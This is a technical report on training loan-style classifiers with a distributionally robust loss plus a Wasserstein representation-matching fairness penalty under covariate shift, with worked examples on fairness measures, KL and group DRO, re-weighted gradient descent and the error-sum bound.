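# Distributionally robust training combined with a fairness penalty under distribution shift

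## The setting, the fairness measures and the combined objective

Distributionally robust training with a fairness penalty trains a classifier on labelled records from one population to make decisions about another. Its training objective is the sum of two terms. The distributionally robust loss measures how badly the classifier predicts in the worst case across a range of populations similar to the labelled one. The fairness penalty measures how differently the classifier represents demographic groups in the new population, which has no labels yet. Researchers have studied each term separately but have tested the sum far less.

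A bank, for example, trains a model to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. Its past applicants belong to two groups. Those in group 0 had incomes at every level, but nearly all those in group 1 applied through one branch in a poor district, so the bank has hardly any records of well-paid applicants from group 1. Then the bank opens an online service, and well-paid members of group 1 begin to apply, while the applicants from group 0 stay much the same. The bank knows each new applicant's income, group and other details, but it will take years to learn who repays, and it may never find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

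The old records, with their known outcomes, are the source data. The new applicants are the target data: inputs and group membership, no labels.

### Covariate shift and its asymmetric form

Write $X$ for a person's inputs (the covariates), $A$ for the group and $Y$ for the true label, with $Y=1$ for someone who would repay. Subscripts $S$ and $T$ stand for source and target. Under covariate shift the mix of people changes while the chance of each label for a given kind of person does not:

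$$P_S(X,A)\neq P_T(X,A),\qquad P_S(Y\mid X,A)=P_T(Y\mid X,A).$$

Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) also use loans to motivate this assumption in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*. Who applies may change with the economy or with people's reasons for applying, and one area may have fewer female applicants than another. The assumption is that two applicants who match on every feature have the same chance of repaying, wherever and whenever they apply.

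The bank's situation is a special case, which Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, named asymmetric covariate shift. One group's inputs change, $P_T(X\mid A=1)\neq P_S(X\mid A=1)$, and the other group's stay put, $P_T(X\mid A=0)=P_S(X\mid A=0)$. They expect it wherever the source data cover one group thoroughly and show the other "only in one part of the domain". Their own example is advertising. Small firms buy few advertisements, so a model that predicts clicks has thin data on them and meets unfamiliar cases later, while large advertisers look the same as ever. (The work began as a preprint, and the AAAI conference published the paper by Havaldar and colleagues in 2024.)

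A change in label rates differs from covariate shift, but the two are easy to confuse because covariate shift usually changes label rates as well. Suppose 500 of 1,000 past applicants repaid, and 300 of the repayers and 100 of the defaulters had high incomes. A high-income applicant then repays with probability 300/400, or 75%, and a low-income applicant with probability 200/600, or 33%. If the share of high-income applicants doubles from 40% to 80% and both probabilities stay the same, the change is a covariate shift. The overall repayment rate rises from 50% to 67%, but a model that had learned the two probabilities would still be right.

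In a second example, a recession halves the number of repayers to 250 in 1,000 but leaves the mix of incomes among repayers and among defaulters unchanged. There are now 150 high-income repayers and 150 high-income defaulters, so a high-income applicant repays with probability 50% instead of 75%. The old model is now wrong about every applicant. This is label shift in its usual strict sense. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines label shift more loosely, as any change in the distribution of labels, so the first example would count as both kinds of shift. Of the 25 methods in its survey table, ten address covariate shift alone and one addresses label shift alone. This imbalance matters in practice, since Havaldar and colleagues concede that the two shifts often occur together in real data and that their own method handles only covariate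 shift.

### Three measures of fairness

Suppose the bank applies its model to 200 new applicants, 100 from each group, and assume for now that we know which of them would repay.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 54 | 6 | 6 | 34 |
| Group 1 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 25 |

Demographic parity holds when the model approves both groups at the same rate. The gap is $|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)|$, where $\hat Y$ is the model's decision. The bank approves 60 people in each group, so the gap is zero.

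Equalised odds compares people with the same true label. Among those who would repay, the model approves 54 of 60 in group 0 and 35 of 50 in group 1, which gives true-positive rates of 0.90 and 0.70. Among those who would default, it approves 6 of 40 in group 0 and 25 of 50 in group 1, which gives false-positive rates of 0.15 and 0.50. The true-positive rates differ by 0.20 and the false-positive rates by 0.35. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) defines the equalised odds gap as the larger of the two differences, here 0.35.

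Accuracy parity requires equal error rates across groups. The model makes 12 mistakes in group 0 and 40 in group 1, so the gap in error rates is 0.28.

The same model is therefore perfectly fair by demographic parity and badly unfair by the other two measures. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* partly for this reason. They observed that demographic parity lets a lender pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match, and that this can happen without ill intent when one group has little training data, as group 1 does here. They also objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect model when the groups' true repayment rates differ. In the table, a model that made no mistakes would approve 60 people from group 0 and 50 from group 1, so its demographic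 parity gap would be 0.10 and its other two gaps would be zero.

Published figures for equalised odds need care because the formula varies. Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, reports the greater of the two differences, as Zhao and colleagues do. Some researchers average the absolute differences, which would give 0.275 here. AIF360, another toolkit, offers an average of the signed differences, here group 1 minus group 0. The false-positive difference is +0.35 and the true-positive difference is −0.20, so the average is 0.075. A model that refuses good applicants from group 1 and also approves bad ones looks nearly fair by this formula because the two differences offset each other. Demographic parity and equalised odds are still the usual pair in recent work, and *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, uses the absolute gaps of both.

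### What the bank can measure without labels

The bank cannot see the whole table, only that it approved 60 people and refused 40 in each group. That is enough to compute the demographic parity gap on the target data, but not the other two measures. The error rate in group 1 could be zero, if all 60 approved members would repay and all 40 refused members would default, or 100%, if the reverse is true. The decisions and group labels are the same in both cases.

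Measuring fairness on the source data instead does not solve the problem, because a correction made there may not carry over to the target data. Rezaei and colleagues tested two existing methods that equalise true-positive rates between men and women on source data, using a German credit dataset whose inputs they had shifted. The gap in true-positive rates on the target data tended to grow with the size of the shift.

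Rezaei and colleagues estimate the missing rates by guessing the labels, using a game between a predictor and an adversary. The adversary assigns labels to the target data to maximise the sum of the predictor's loss and unfairness, subject to matching certain statistics of the source data, and the predictor minimises this maximum. Their equalised odds penalty therefore depends on assigned labels rather than observed ones. They don't need assigned labels to measure demographic parity, because it compares people by group alone.

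The method this report examines is simpler. It puts a penalty on the classifier's internal representation of each applicant, which the bank can always compute for the target data.

### Encoder, head and the matching penalty

A neural network classifier can be split into an encoder and a head. The encoder $g$ maps the inputs $X$ to a list of numbers $Z=g(X)$, called the representation, and the head $h$ maps the representation to a predicted probability, so the whole classifier is $F(X)=h(g(X))$. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, write this as a chain, $X\to Z\to\hat Y$, in which the prediction depends on the applicant only through $Z$. The split can be made at any layer. Havaldar and colleagues use four layers, with the first two as the encoder and the last two as the head. Their classifier does not take the group as an input, but their training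 procedure uses it.

The chain gives a reason to match representations. If the encoder gives group 0 and group 1 the same distribution of $Z$, then every head produces the same distribution of predictions for both groups. Demographic parity therefore holds whatever the head has learned, and checking this requires no labels.

To turn the idea into a penalty one needs a distance between two distributions, and Havaldar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein-2 distance, for ease of implementation. Picture each group's representations as a pile of earth. A transport plan specifies how much earth to move from each spot in one pile to each spot in the other until the piles have the same shape. The cost of a plan is the amount moved times the squared distance, added up over all the moves, and the Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the cheapest plan's cost:

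$$W_2(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\int \lVert x-y\rVert^2\,d\gamma(x,y)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two distributions and $\gamma$ ranges over all plans that start from $\mu$ and end at $\nu$.

Suppose each group has two applicants with equal weight, and the representation is a single number. Group 0 is at the points 0 and 2, and group 1 is at 3 and 5. Sending 0 to 3 and 2 to 5 gives a mean squared distance of $\tfrac12\cdot 9+\tfrac12\cdot 9=9$. Sending 0 to 5 and 2 to 3 gives $\tfrac12\cdot 25+\tfrac12\cdot 1=13$. The first plan gives the minimum, so the distance between the groups is $\sqrt 9=3$. If training moves group 1 to 1 and 3, the distance drops to 1, and if it moves group 1 to 0 and 2, the distance is zero. Matching the averages is not enough to make the distance zero. If both members of group 1 are at 1, the two groups have the same mean but the distance is still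 1.

The procedure is the same with real samples, but there are more quantities to track. *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2013) writes the calculation as a linear programme whose unknowns are the amounts to move between each pair of points. Havaldar and colleagues keep only 50 unlabelled target records in their main experiments, so if the groups were equal in size there would be 25 × 25 = 625 unknowns, which makes a small linear programme. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that the distance is a true metric, so it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

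The matching penalty is then

$$L_{W}(D_T)=W_2(\hat\mu_0,\hat\mu_1),$$

where $D_T$ is the set of target records and $\hat\mu_a$ spreads equal weight over the representations $g(X_i)$ of its members from group $a$. Training adjusts the encoder to make this number small.

The penalty does not use labels, so it can be zero when the encoder places the repayers of group 0 where it places the defaulters of group 1. In the example above, the distance would not change if the person at 0 defaulted in one group and repaid in the other. The penalty also depends on scale. An encoder that halves every representation halves the distance without making the groups harder to tell apart, and the head can compensate by doubling its weights. A small penalty is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, unless something else in the training constrains the scale.

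### The ideal objective and a substitute for it

If the bank had labels for its new applicants, it could train on what it cares about. Havaldar and colleagues write that objective as

$$\min_{g,h}\;\hat R_T(h\circ g)+\lambda\,L_W(D_T).$$

The first term, $\hat R_T$, is the average loss on the target data. The loss for one person is the cross-entropy, $-\log$ of the probability the model assigned to the true label. The weight $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much accuracy to give up for similarity between the groups.

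The bank can compute the penalty but not $\hat R_T$, which depends on whether the new applicants repay. Suppose the model gives a new applicant an 80% chance of repaying. The loss is $-\ln 0.8=0.22$ if the applicant repays and $-\ln 0.2=1.61$ if not. Without the outcomes, the average loss over 50 such applicants could be anywhere between these two values. So any practical method has to replace $\hat R_T$ with something else.

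The most obvious stand-in is the average loss on the source data, which is the ordinary training objective (empirical risk minimisation). It weights each kind of applicant in proportion to its share of the old records, so in the bank's case well-paid members of group 1 get almost no weight.

Another candidate is importance weighting, which multiplies each source record's loss by the density ratio $P_T(X,A)/P_S(X,A)$, target over source, so that records resembling the new applicants count for more. With unlimited data, the weighted average equals the target loss, provided the source data cover every kind of person in the target data. Where the source data are sparse, a few records get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. If source and target are two bell curves of the same width with centres $d$ standard deviations apart, the average of the ratio over the target data is $e^{d^2}$,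 which is about 55 at two standard deviations and 8,100 at three. Rezaei and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that this average is unbounded even for slightly different centres, since it is finite for any $d$, but their practical concern is still valid because it grows so quickly.

The simple combination uses a distributionally robust loss instead:

$$\min_{g,h}\;\Big[\max_{Q\in\mathcal U(P_S)}\mathbb E_Q\,\ell(h(g(X)),Y)\Big]+\lambda\,L_W(D_T).$$

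Here $\ell$ is the loss on one person, and $\mathcal U(P_S)$ is a set of distributions near the source distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains against the distribution in that set that gives the current model its highest loss. The bank does not know the target loss, but if the target population lies inside the set, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on it, so making the worst-case loss small also makes the target loss small. DRO needs no density ratio, and an existing robust training method can be used with little change. Havaldar and colleagues tried this with one such method and found a worse balance of accuracy and fairness than with their own.

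The two terms use separate data. The robust loss uses source records and their labels, while the matching penalty uses the new applicants' records without any outcomes. The terms share only the encoder, so training has to find one that keeps both terms low.

### Trade-off curves and the Pareto front

An objective with a weight $\lambda$ defines a family of models, one for each value of $\lambda$. Researchers usually train at several values, plot each model's error against its unfairness, and join the points to form a trade-off curve. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1,000 on Adult, a set of US census records, and recorded the fairness gaps and the error at each step. To draw such a curve for equalised odds, the experimenter must hold back the true target labels for scoring, which is possible in a benchmark but not for the bank.

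One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as fair, and better on at least one of the two. The Pareto front is the set of models in the comparison that no other model dominates. Between models on the front, a gain in fairness always comes with a loss of accuracy and vice versa, so the choice depends on how much one values each.

Havaldar and colleagues varied the weight on matching in their own method, using the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year and the groups are men and women. Their method also has a third term, which they held fixed. Each figure is a mean over 50 runs.

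| Weight on matching | Error, % | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 0.099 |
| 0.005 | 14.9 | 0.098 |
| 0.01 | 14.8 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 17.9 | 0.074 |
| 1.0 | 42.3 | 0.093 |

The model at 0.01 has the lowest error and a smaller gap than every model except the one at 0.1, so it dominates the other four. The model at 0.1 has a gap smaller by 0.001, which formally puts both models on the Pareto front. That difference in means is noise, because the gaps vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 or more, so in practice the front contains only the model at 0.01.

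The sweep also doesn't show a smooth trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Havaldar and colleagues describe the gap as improving gradually as the weight rises, but it first gets slightly worse, then drops, and at the largest weight is back where it started, with nearly three times the error. They attribute this to overfitting, because with so few target records, a strong penalty fits the representations to the particular people in the sample. The variation in error at a weight of 0.1 is consistent with that explanation: the mean is 18% and the standard deviation is 16 percentage points, so some runs probably went well while others failed outright.

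## What theory says a robust source loss protects against

The robust half of the simple combination learns only from the old labelled records, so the help it can give new applicants depends on which populations its set contains. Write $\ell_F$ for the loss of a classifier $F$ on one person. DRO picks the classifier with the mildest worst case,

$$\min_F\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q\,\|\,P_S)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell_F],$$

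where $D$ measures how far a population $Q$ lies from the source and $\rho$ is the radius of the set. The worst case is guaranteed to bound the target loss only if the target population lies within that radius. The bank has no way to check this, because, as Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out, an unlabelled target sample cannot confirm it.

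### The Kullback–Leibler version

A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathbb E_Q[\log(Q/P_S)]$, which is zero when the populations are identical. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart, it equals $d^2/2$. For a population consisting only of a subgroup with share $\alpha$ of the source, it equals $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 2.3 for a tenth of the source and 4.6 for a hundredth. A KL ball of radius 2.3 therefore contains every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the source, even if nobody recorded who belongs to it. This guarantee is strong, but it also means that a classifier that is wrong on a tenth of the source records has a worst-case error of 100%, because those records could themselves be the subgroup.

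The worst case has a simple formula. Let $r=Q/P_S$ be the weight that $Q$ gives each kind of record relative to the source. The task is to maximise $\mathbb E_{P_S}[r\,\ell_F]$ while the weights average one and $\mathbb E_{P_S}[r\log r]$ stays within $\rho$. Charge a price of $1/\gamma$ per unit of divergence (this $\gamma$ is a positive number, unrelated to the transport plan in the previous section) and maximise

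$$\mathbb E_{P_S}[r\,\ell_F]-\tfrac1\gamma\,\mathbb E_{P_S}[r\log r].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $r^*=e^{\gamma\ell_F}/\mathbb E_{P_S}[e^{\gamma\ell_F}]$. Substituting $r^*$ back in cancels the two terms in $\ell_F$ and leaves

$$\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb E_{P_S}\big[e^{\gamma\ell_F}\big].$$

This is the dual form of the KL problem. The exact worst-case loss is this formula plus $\rho/\gamma$, minimized over $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ fixed at its minimizing value, $\rho/\gamma$ is a constant, so it doesn't affect which classifier has the lowest loss. The formula approaches the average loss as $\gamma$ goes to zero and the largest loss in the data as $\gamma$ grows.

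Suppose the source has two equally common records, and the model gives their true outcomes probabilities of 80% and 20%. The losses are 0.22 and 1.61, with an average of 0.92. At $\gamma=1$ the exponentials of the losses are 1.25 and 5, so the robust loss is $\log 3.125=1.14$ and the weights $r^*$ are 0.4 and 1.6. The gradient of the robust loss is the average of the records' gradients under these weights. Minimising the robust loss is therefore ordinary training with weights that are recalculated as the model changes, and here the harder record counts four times as much as the easier one.

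### Re-weighted gradient descent

Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, turned this into a training method, RGD, which Havaldar and colleagues used as the robust loss in their test of the simple combination. At each step RGD draws a small batch of records and computes the loss $\ell_i$ of each. It gives each record the weight

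$$w_i=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\min(\ell_i,\tau)}{\tau+1}\Big),$$

multiplies each record's gradient by its weight, averages the results over the batch, and updates the model with that average. The constant $\tau$ is the clipping level, above which a larger loss brings no further weight. Here are the weights for a batch of three applicants with $\tau=1$.

| Probability given to the true outcome | Loss | RGD weight | Share of total | Weight without clipping | Share of total |
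|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.12 | 27% | 1.12 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.41 | 34% | 1.41 | 20% |
| 5% | 3.00 | 1.65 | 39% | 4.47 | 64% |

Clipping limits how unevenly RGD can weight the examples. Cross-entropy is never negative, so $\min(\ell_i,\tau)$ lies between 0 and $\tau$, and every weight lies between 1 and $e^{\tau/(\tau+1)}$. The exponent is below one for any $\tau$, so the largest weight is always less than $e$ (about 2.72) times the smallest. At $\tau=1$, it is at most 1.65 times the smallest.

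To see how small that is, suppose well-paid members of group 1 make up 1% of the bank's old records and half of its new applicants. Matching the new mix would require weights 99 times larger for them than for everyone else. Even if every one of them had a huge loss and everyone else had none, RGD could raise their share of the total weight from 1% to only 2.7%. RGD therefore covers a KL divergence of about 0.01 in this direction, while the actual shift is 1.6.

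The theory behind RGD also concerns a smaller problem than a change of population, namely an unlucky sample from the source population. Kumar and colleagues motivate RGD with a result for radii that shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. For such radii, the robust loss is roughly the average loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. That extra term provides the protection. The paper reported modest gains on the models of the time. Accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection rose from 78.4% to 79.1%, and average accuracy on DomainBed, which tests image classifiers on unfamiliar styles of picture, rose from 69.9% to 70.6%.

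### Lower confidence, same decisions

A KL ball without clipping covers larger shifts, but its worst cases often don't match the shift the bank faces. The weights $r^*$ depend on the loss, which depends on the outcome as well as the inputs. The worst case can therefore make high earners default more often, which covariate shift rules out.

In the earlier example, 75% of high-income applicants repay, and ordinary training on enough data predicts 75%. With $\gamma=1$, robust training picks the prediction $p$ that minimises $0.75/p+0.25/(1-p)$, which is 63%. For the low-income applicants, 33% of whom repay, it predicts 41%. Both robust predictions are closer to 50%, but neither crosses it, so a bank that approves anyone above 50% makes the same decisions as before.

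Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for balls built from f-divergences, the family of distances of the form $\mathbb E_P[f(Q/P)]$ that includes KL. Given unlimited data, a fully flexible model and any of the usual classification losses, robust training leads to the same decisions as ordinary training. With a restricted model, the decisions can differ, because improving them for one kind of applicant can worsen them for another. Hu and colleagues show that for restricted models with a single numerical output, robust training amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss function.

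When the loss counts mistakes directly, the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball depends only on the ordinary error rate. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, show that for a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, where $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, a classifier with source error $p$ has worst-case error $p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}$, capped at 100%. At $\rho=0.5$, a source error of 5% becomes 27% and one of 10% becomes 40%. The classifier with the lowest source error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so minimizing the average error count would already find it.

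If two classifiers have the same total error, they have the same worst-case error over an f-divergence ball, even if one spreads its mistakes evenly across groups and the other makes them all on group 1. Minimizing this worst-case error therefore does not favor the fairer classifier.

Controlling the worst case also takes more data. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show this for the case where some available classifier makes no mistakes. To bring the error below $\varepsilon$, ordinary learning needs a number of records that grows as $1/\varepsilon$, while controlling the worst case over a chi-squared ball needs a number that grows as $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ once $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\rho$.

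### Group DRO

One way out is a smaller set that contains only plausible shifts. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define groups in advance and let only their proportions vary. The set consists of all mixtures $\sum_g q_gP_g$ of the groups' source distributions $P_g$. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, and the objective becomes

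$$\min_F\;\max_g\;\mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell_F].$$

The training algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it chooses a group at random and draws a record from it. It multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $\ell$ is the record's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then takes a gradient step on the record, scaled by the group's new weight. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the record comes from group 1 with a loss of 1.61. Group 1's weight becomes $0.5\times e^{0.161}=0.587$ before rescaling and 0.54 after, which leaves 0.46 for group 0.

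These updates compound. If the losses stayed at 1.61 in group 1 and 0.22 in group 0, group 1's weight would be 16 times group 0's after 20 draws from each group. Group DRO has no equivalent of RGD's cap of 2.72, so it can correct a much larger imbalance.

However, the set excludes asymmetric covariate shift, because every mixture keeps each group's input distribution as it was in the source. Raising the weight of group 1 puts more weight on the bank's old applicants from the poor district, but it doesn't add the well-paid ones who now apply online. The bank could treat well-paid members of group 1 as a separate group, but it would need enough records of them to estimate their loss.

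### When the model fits every record

All of these methods re-weight losses, so they need losses that are not all near zero. A large neural network can fit every training record almost perfectly, and then RGD's weights are all close to 1 and every group's training loss in group DRO is near zero.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on two image tasks in which the background or the person's sex usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA it classifies celebrities' hair colour, and blond men are the rare group. The table gives the worst group's accuracy on new images.

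| Dataset | Standard settings, average loss | Standard settings, group DRO | Strong weight penalty, average loss | Strong weight penalty, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |

With standard settings, average-loss training and group DRO both fitted the training images perfectly, and group DRO helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. Its large gains came when a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights stopped the network from fitting every training image, so that it had to make some mistakes. Average-loss training made these mistakes on the rare group, which group DRO avoided. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

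Even with the penalty, the Waterbirds model generalised less well on small groups. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size, so that training would give small groups more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

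Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain the failure mathematically. In a linear model with more parameters than records and a squared loss, each training step adds multiples of the records' input vectors to the parameters. Re-weighting changes the multiples but not the vectors, and only one solution reachable this way fits every record. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at the same model as average-loss training. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, and show that regularisation doesn't help unless it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

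A small model of loan repayment is less exposed to this problem than an image network. Applicants with the same features can have different outcomes, so the loss stays above zero unless the model memorises individuals.

### Inputs that the source lacks

Reweighting can increase the share of a kind of record already in the data, but it cannot add a kind that is missing. If $P_S$ gives an event zero probability, so does every population in a KL ball around it. In practice the ball is centered on the bank's sample. If none of the 1,000 old records belongs to a well-paid member of group 1, no population in the ball includes such people, however large the radius, even if they were rare rather than absent among the bank's potential customers.

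Kepplinger and Vidyashankar object that a ball centred on the source also makes no use of the unlabelled target inputs. This applies to the simple combination, where the robust loss would be the same whoever applied online. They propose keeping only the populations close to both the source and a second centre, which combines the target's inputs with the source's label probabilities. If KL divergence is used for both, each source record's weight, apart from an extra tilt towards high losses, is $(p_T/p_S)^\alpha$, the density ratio of target to source raised to a power between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ this is average-loss training, and at $\alpha=1$ it is full importance weighting. If well-paid members of group 1 are 50 times as common in the target as in the source, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives them a weight of about 7. The method still requires the source and target inputs to overlap, and it brings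 back the density ratio that DRO was meant to avoid.

A Wasserstein ball can include populations with inputs that the source lacks, because it allows records to be moved as well as re-weighted. The radius limits the total movement, which is measured using a chosen distance between points (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026, *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*). Raising the income on 5% of the bank's records by $20,000 moves income by an average of $1,000 per record, but someone has to decide how a change in income compares with a change in age or job.

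The user also has to decide whether a record keeps its label when it moves. If it does, a defaulter with a middling income becomes a well-paid defaulter, whether or not well-paid people tend to default. If labels can change too, the user must choose how heavily to penalize a change. The old records contain no evidence about well-paid members of group 1, so the result for them depends on these choices.

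### Outliers

A record may have a high loss because it belongs to a neglected group or because it contains a typing error. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) examined this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training records. They compared average-loss training with chi-squared DRO and with a method that minimises the average loss over the fraction of records with the highest losses. Both robust methods had lower accuracy than average-loss training, overall and in the worst demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

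The researchers then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 records were gone. The robust methods became stable and accurate on the remaining data. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the robust methods performed much worse, while average-loss training performed only slightly worse. The flipping test is clearer evidence because deleting a fifth of the data by loss removes hard but genuine cases along with errors.

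The same ambiguity affects their remedy, which drops a small fraction of the highest-loss records in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. A well-paid member of group 1 whom the bank's model badly misjudges looks just like an error, so the filter might discard the few records the bank most needs. RGD's clipping keeps such records but limits their influence, which protects it from bad labels but also makes it too weak for a large shift. Kumar and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured 88.9% accuracy for RGD against 70.8% for average-loss training. An unclipped KL method reached 73.2%, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs.

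### When robustness pays on a shifted target

Most guarantees for DRO concern either the source population or the worst case in the set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the excess loss on a particular target, meaning the loss beyond that of the best possible decision there. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance from source to target, $r$ the radius of a Wasserstein ball, and $L$ the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. Leaving out sampling error and a term common to both methods, the bounds are

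$$\text{average loss: } L\,d,\qquad\qquad \text{DRO: } L\max(d-r,0)+\Lambda_r.$$

The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is how much the worst-case loss in the ball exceeds the source loss, for the decision that is best on the source. It is at most $Lr$. So as long as the radius does not exceed the true shift, the DRO bound is no worse than the other bound, and it is better whenever $\Lambda_r$ is less than $Lr$. Once the ball contains the target, a larger radius only adds to the penalty.

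A smaller bound does not necessarily mean a better decision. In one example from Li and colleagues, all the source data are at the point 1, and $L=1$. For any radius below 1, DRO makes the same decision as average-loss training. With a radius of 0.5, both bounds are 0.8 when the target is at 1.8. When the target is at 1.2, the DRO bound is 0.5 and the average-loss bound is 0.2.

Simulations of a shop that stocks two products show that the direction of the shift matters as much as its size. Running out of the second product costs more, so DRO orders extra of it. When demand rose mainly for the second product, DRO beat average-loss training if its radius, the size of shift it assumes, was well below the true shift. When demand rose mainly for the first, DRO performed about the same as average-loss training at small radii and increasingly worse at large ones. Across 500 random shift directions,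 with the radius equal to the true shift, DRO performed better overall than average-loss training as the shift grew, though not in every direction.

These bounds assume a bounded loss and a Wasserstein ball, so they do not carry over to RGD, and the simulations concern stock orders rather than classifiers. The direction of the shift is still relevant to the bank, because a robust loss improves the model on the old records it handles badly, and this helps new applicants only if they resemble those records.

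## What theory and tests say about matching the groups' representations

What the matching penalty can achieve without the new applicants' outcomes depends largely on how far the groups' true label rates differ.

### Marginal and class-conditional matching

The bank's penalty aims at marginal matching, where the representation $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups. Class-conditional matching requires this separately among people with the same true label, so it compares repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters. If the head and the approval threshold are the same for everyone, exact matching of either kind guarantees a form of fairness:

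$$P(Z\mid A=0)=P(Z\mid A=1)\;\Rightarrow\;P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1),$$

$$P(Z\mid Y=y,A=0)=P(Z\mid Y=y,A=1)\;\Rightarrow\;P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=1).$$

The top line is the earlier argument for demographic parity, which works because the decision depends only on $Z$. The bottom line applies it separately to repayers and defaulters, which gives equalised odds.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) connects matching the groups' representations to research on distribution shift, where several methods match class-conditional distributions across environments, such as a source and a target population. If the environments are demographic groups, the same methods aim at equalised odds.

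When the groups' label rates differ, no useful classifier satisfies both criteria. Write $\pi_a$ for the label rate in group $a$, the share of its members who would repay, and TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. The approval rate in group $a$ is

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=\pi_a\,\mathrm{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a.$$

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their approval rates differ by $(\pi_0-\pi_1)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$, where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the groups' repayment rates. Exact marginal matching of the representations makes the approval rates equal. If repayment rates differ, a classifier using only those representations can therefore satisfy equalised odds only if it approves defaulters as often as repayers.

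### The error-sum bound

Parity also costs accuracy when label rates differ. Zhao and Gordon proved that the two groups' error rates, $e_0$ and $e_1$, must then add up to at least the difference in label rates. If a share $\pi_a$ of a group would repay and the model approves a share $q$, it gets at least $|\pi_a-q|$ of the group wrong, however well it chooses whom to approve. Parity makes $q$ the same in both groups, so

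$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|\pi_0-q|+|\pi_1-q|\;\ge\;|\pi_0-\pi_1|.$$

Suppose 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 would repay a loan, and the bank knows exactly who they are. Suppose also that it approves the same share of each group, choosing repayers before defaulters.

| Share approved in each group | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Sum | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0.67 |
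| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0.22 |

The bank can shift errors between the groups but cannot reduce the sum of their error rates below 20 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. Zhao and Gordon showed that under approximate parity the minimum sum falls by the size of the parity gap, so allowing a gap of 5 points would lower it from 20 to 15.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If group 1 made up 5% of applicants and the bank approved 30% of each group, its overall error could be as low as 1% even if it made the wrong decision about a fifth of group 1.

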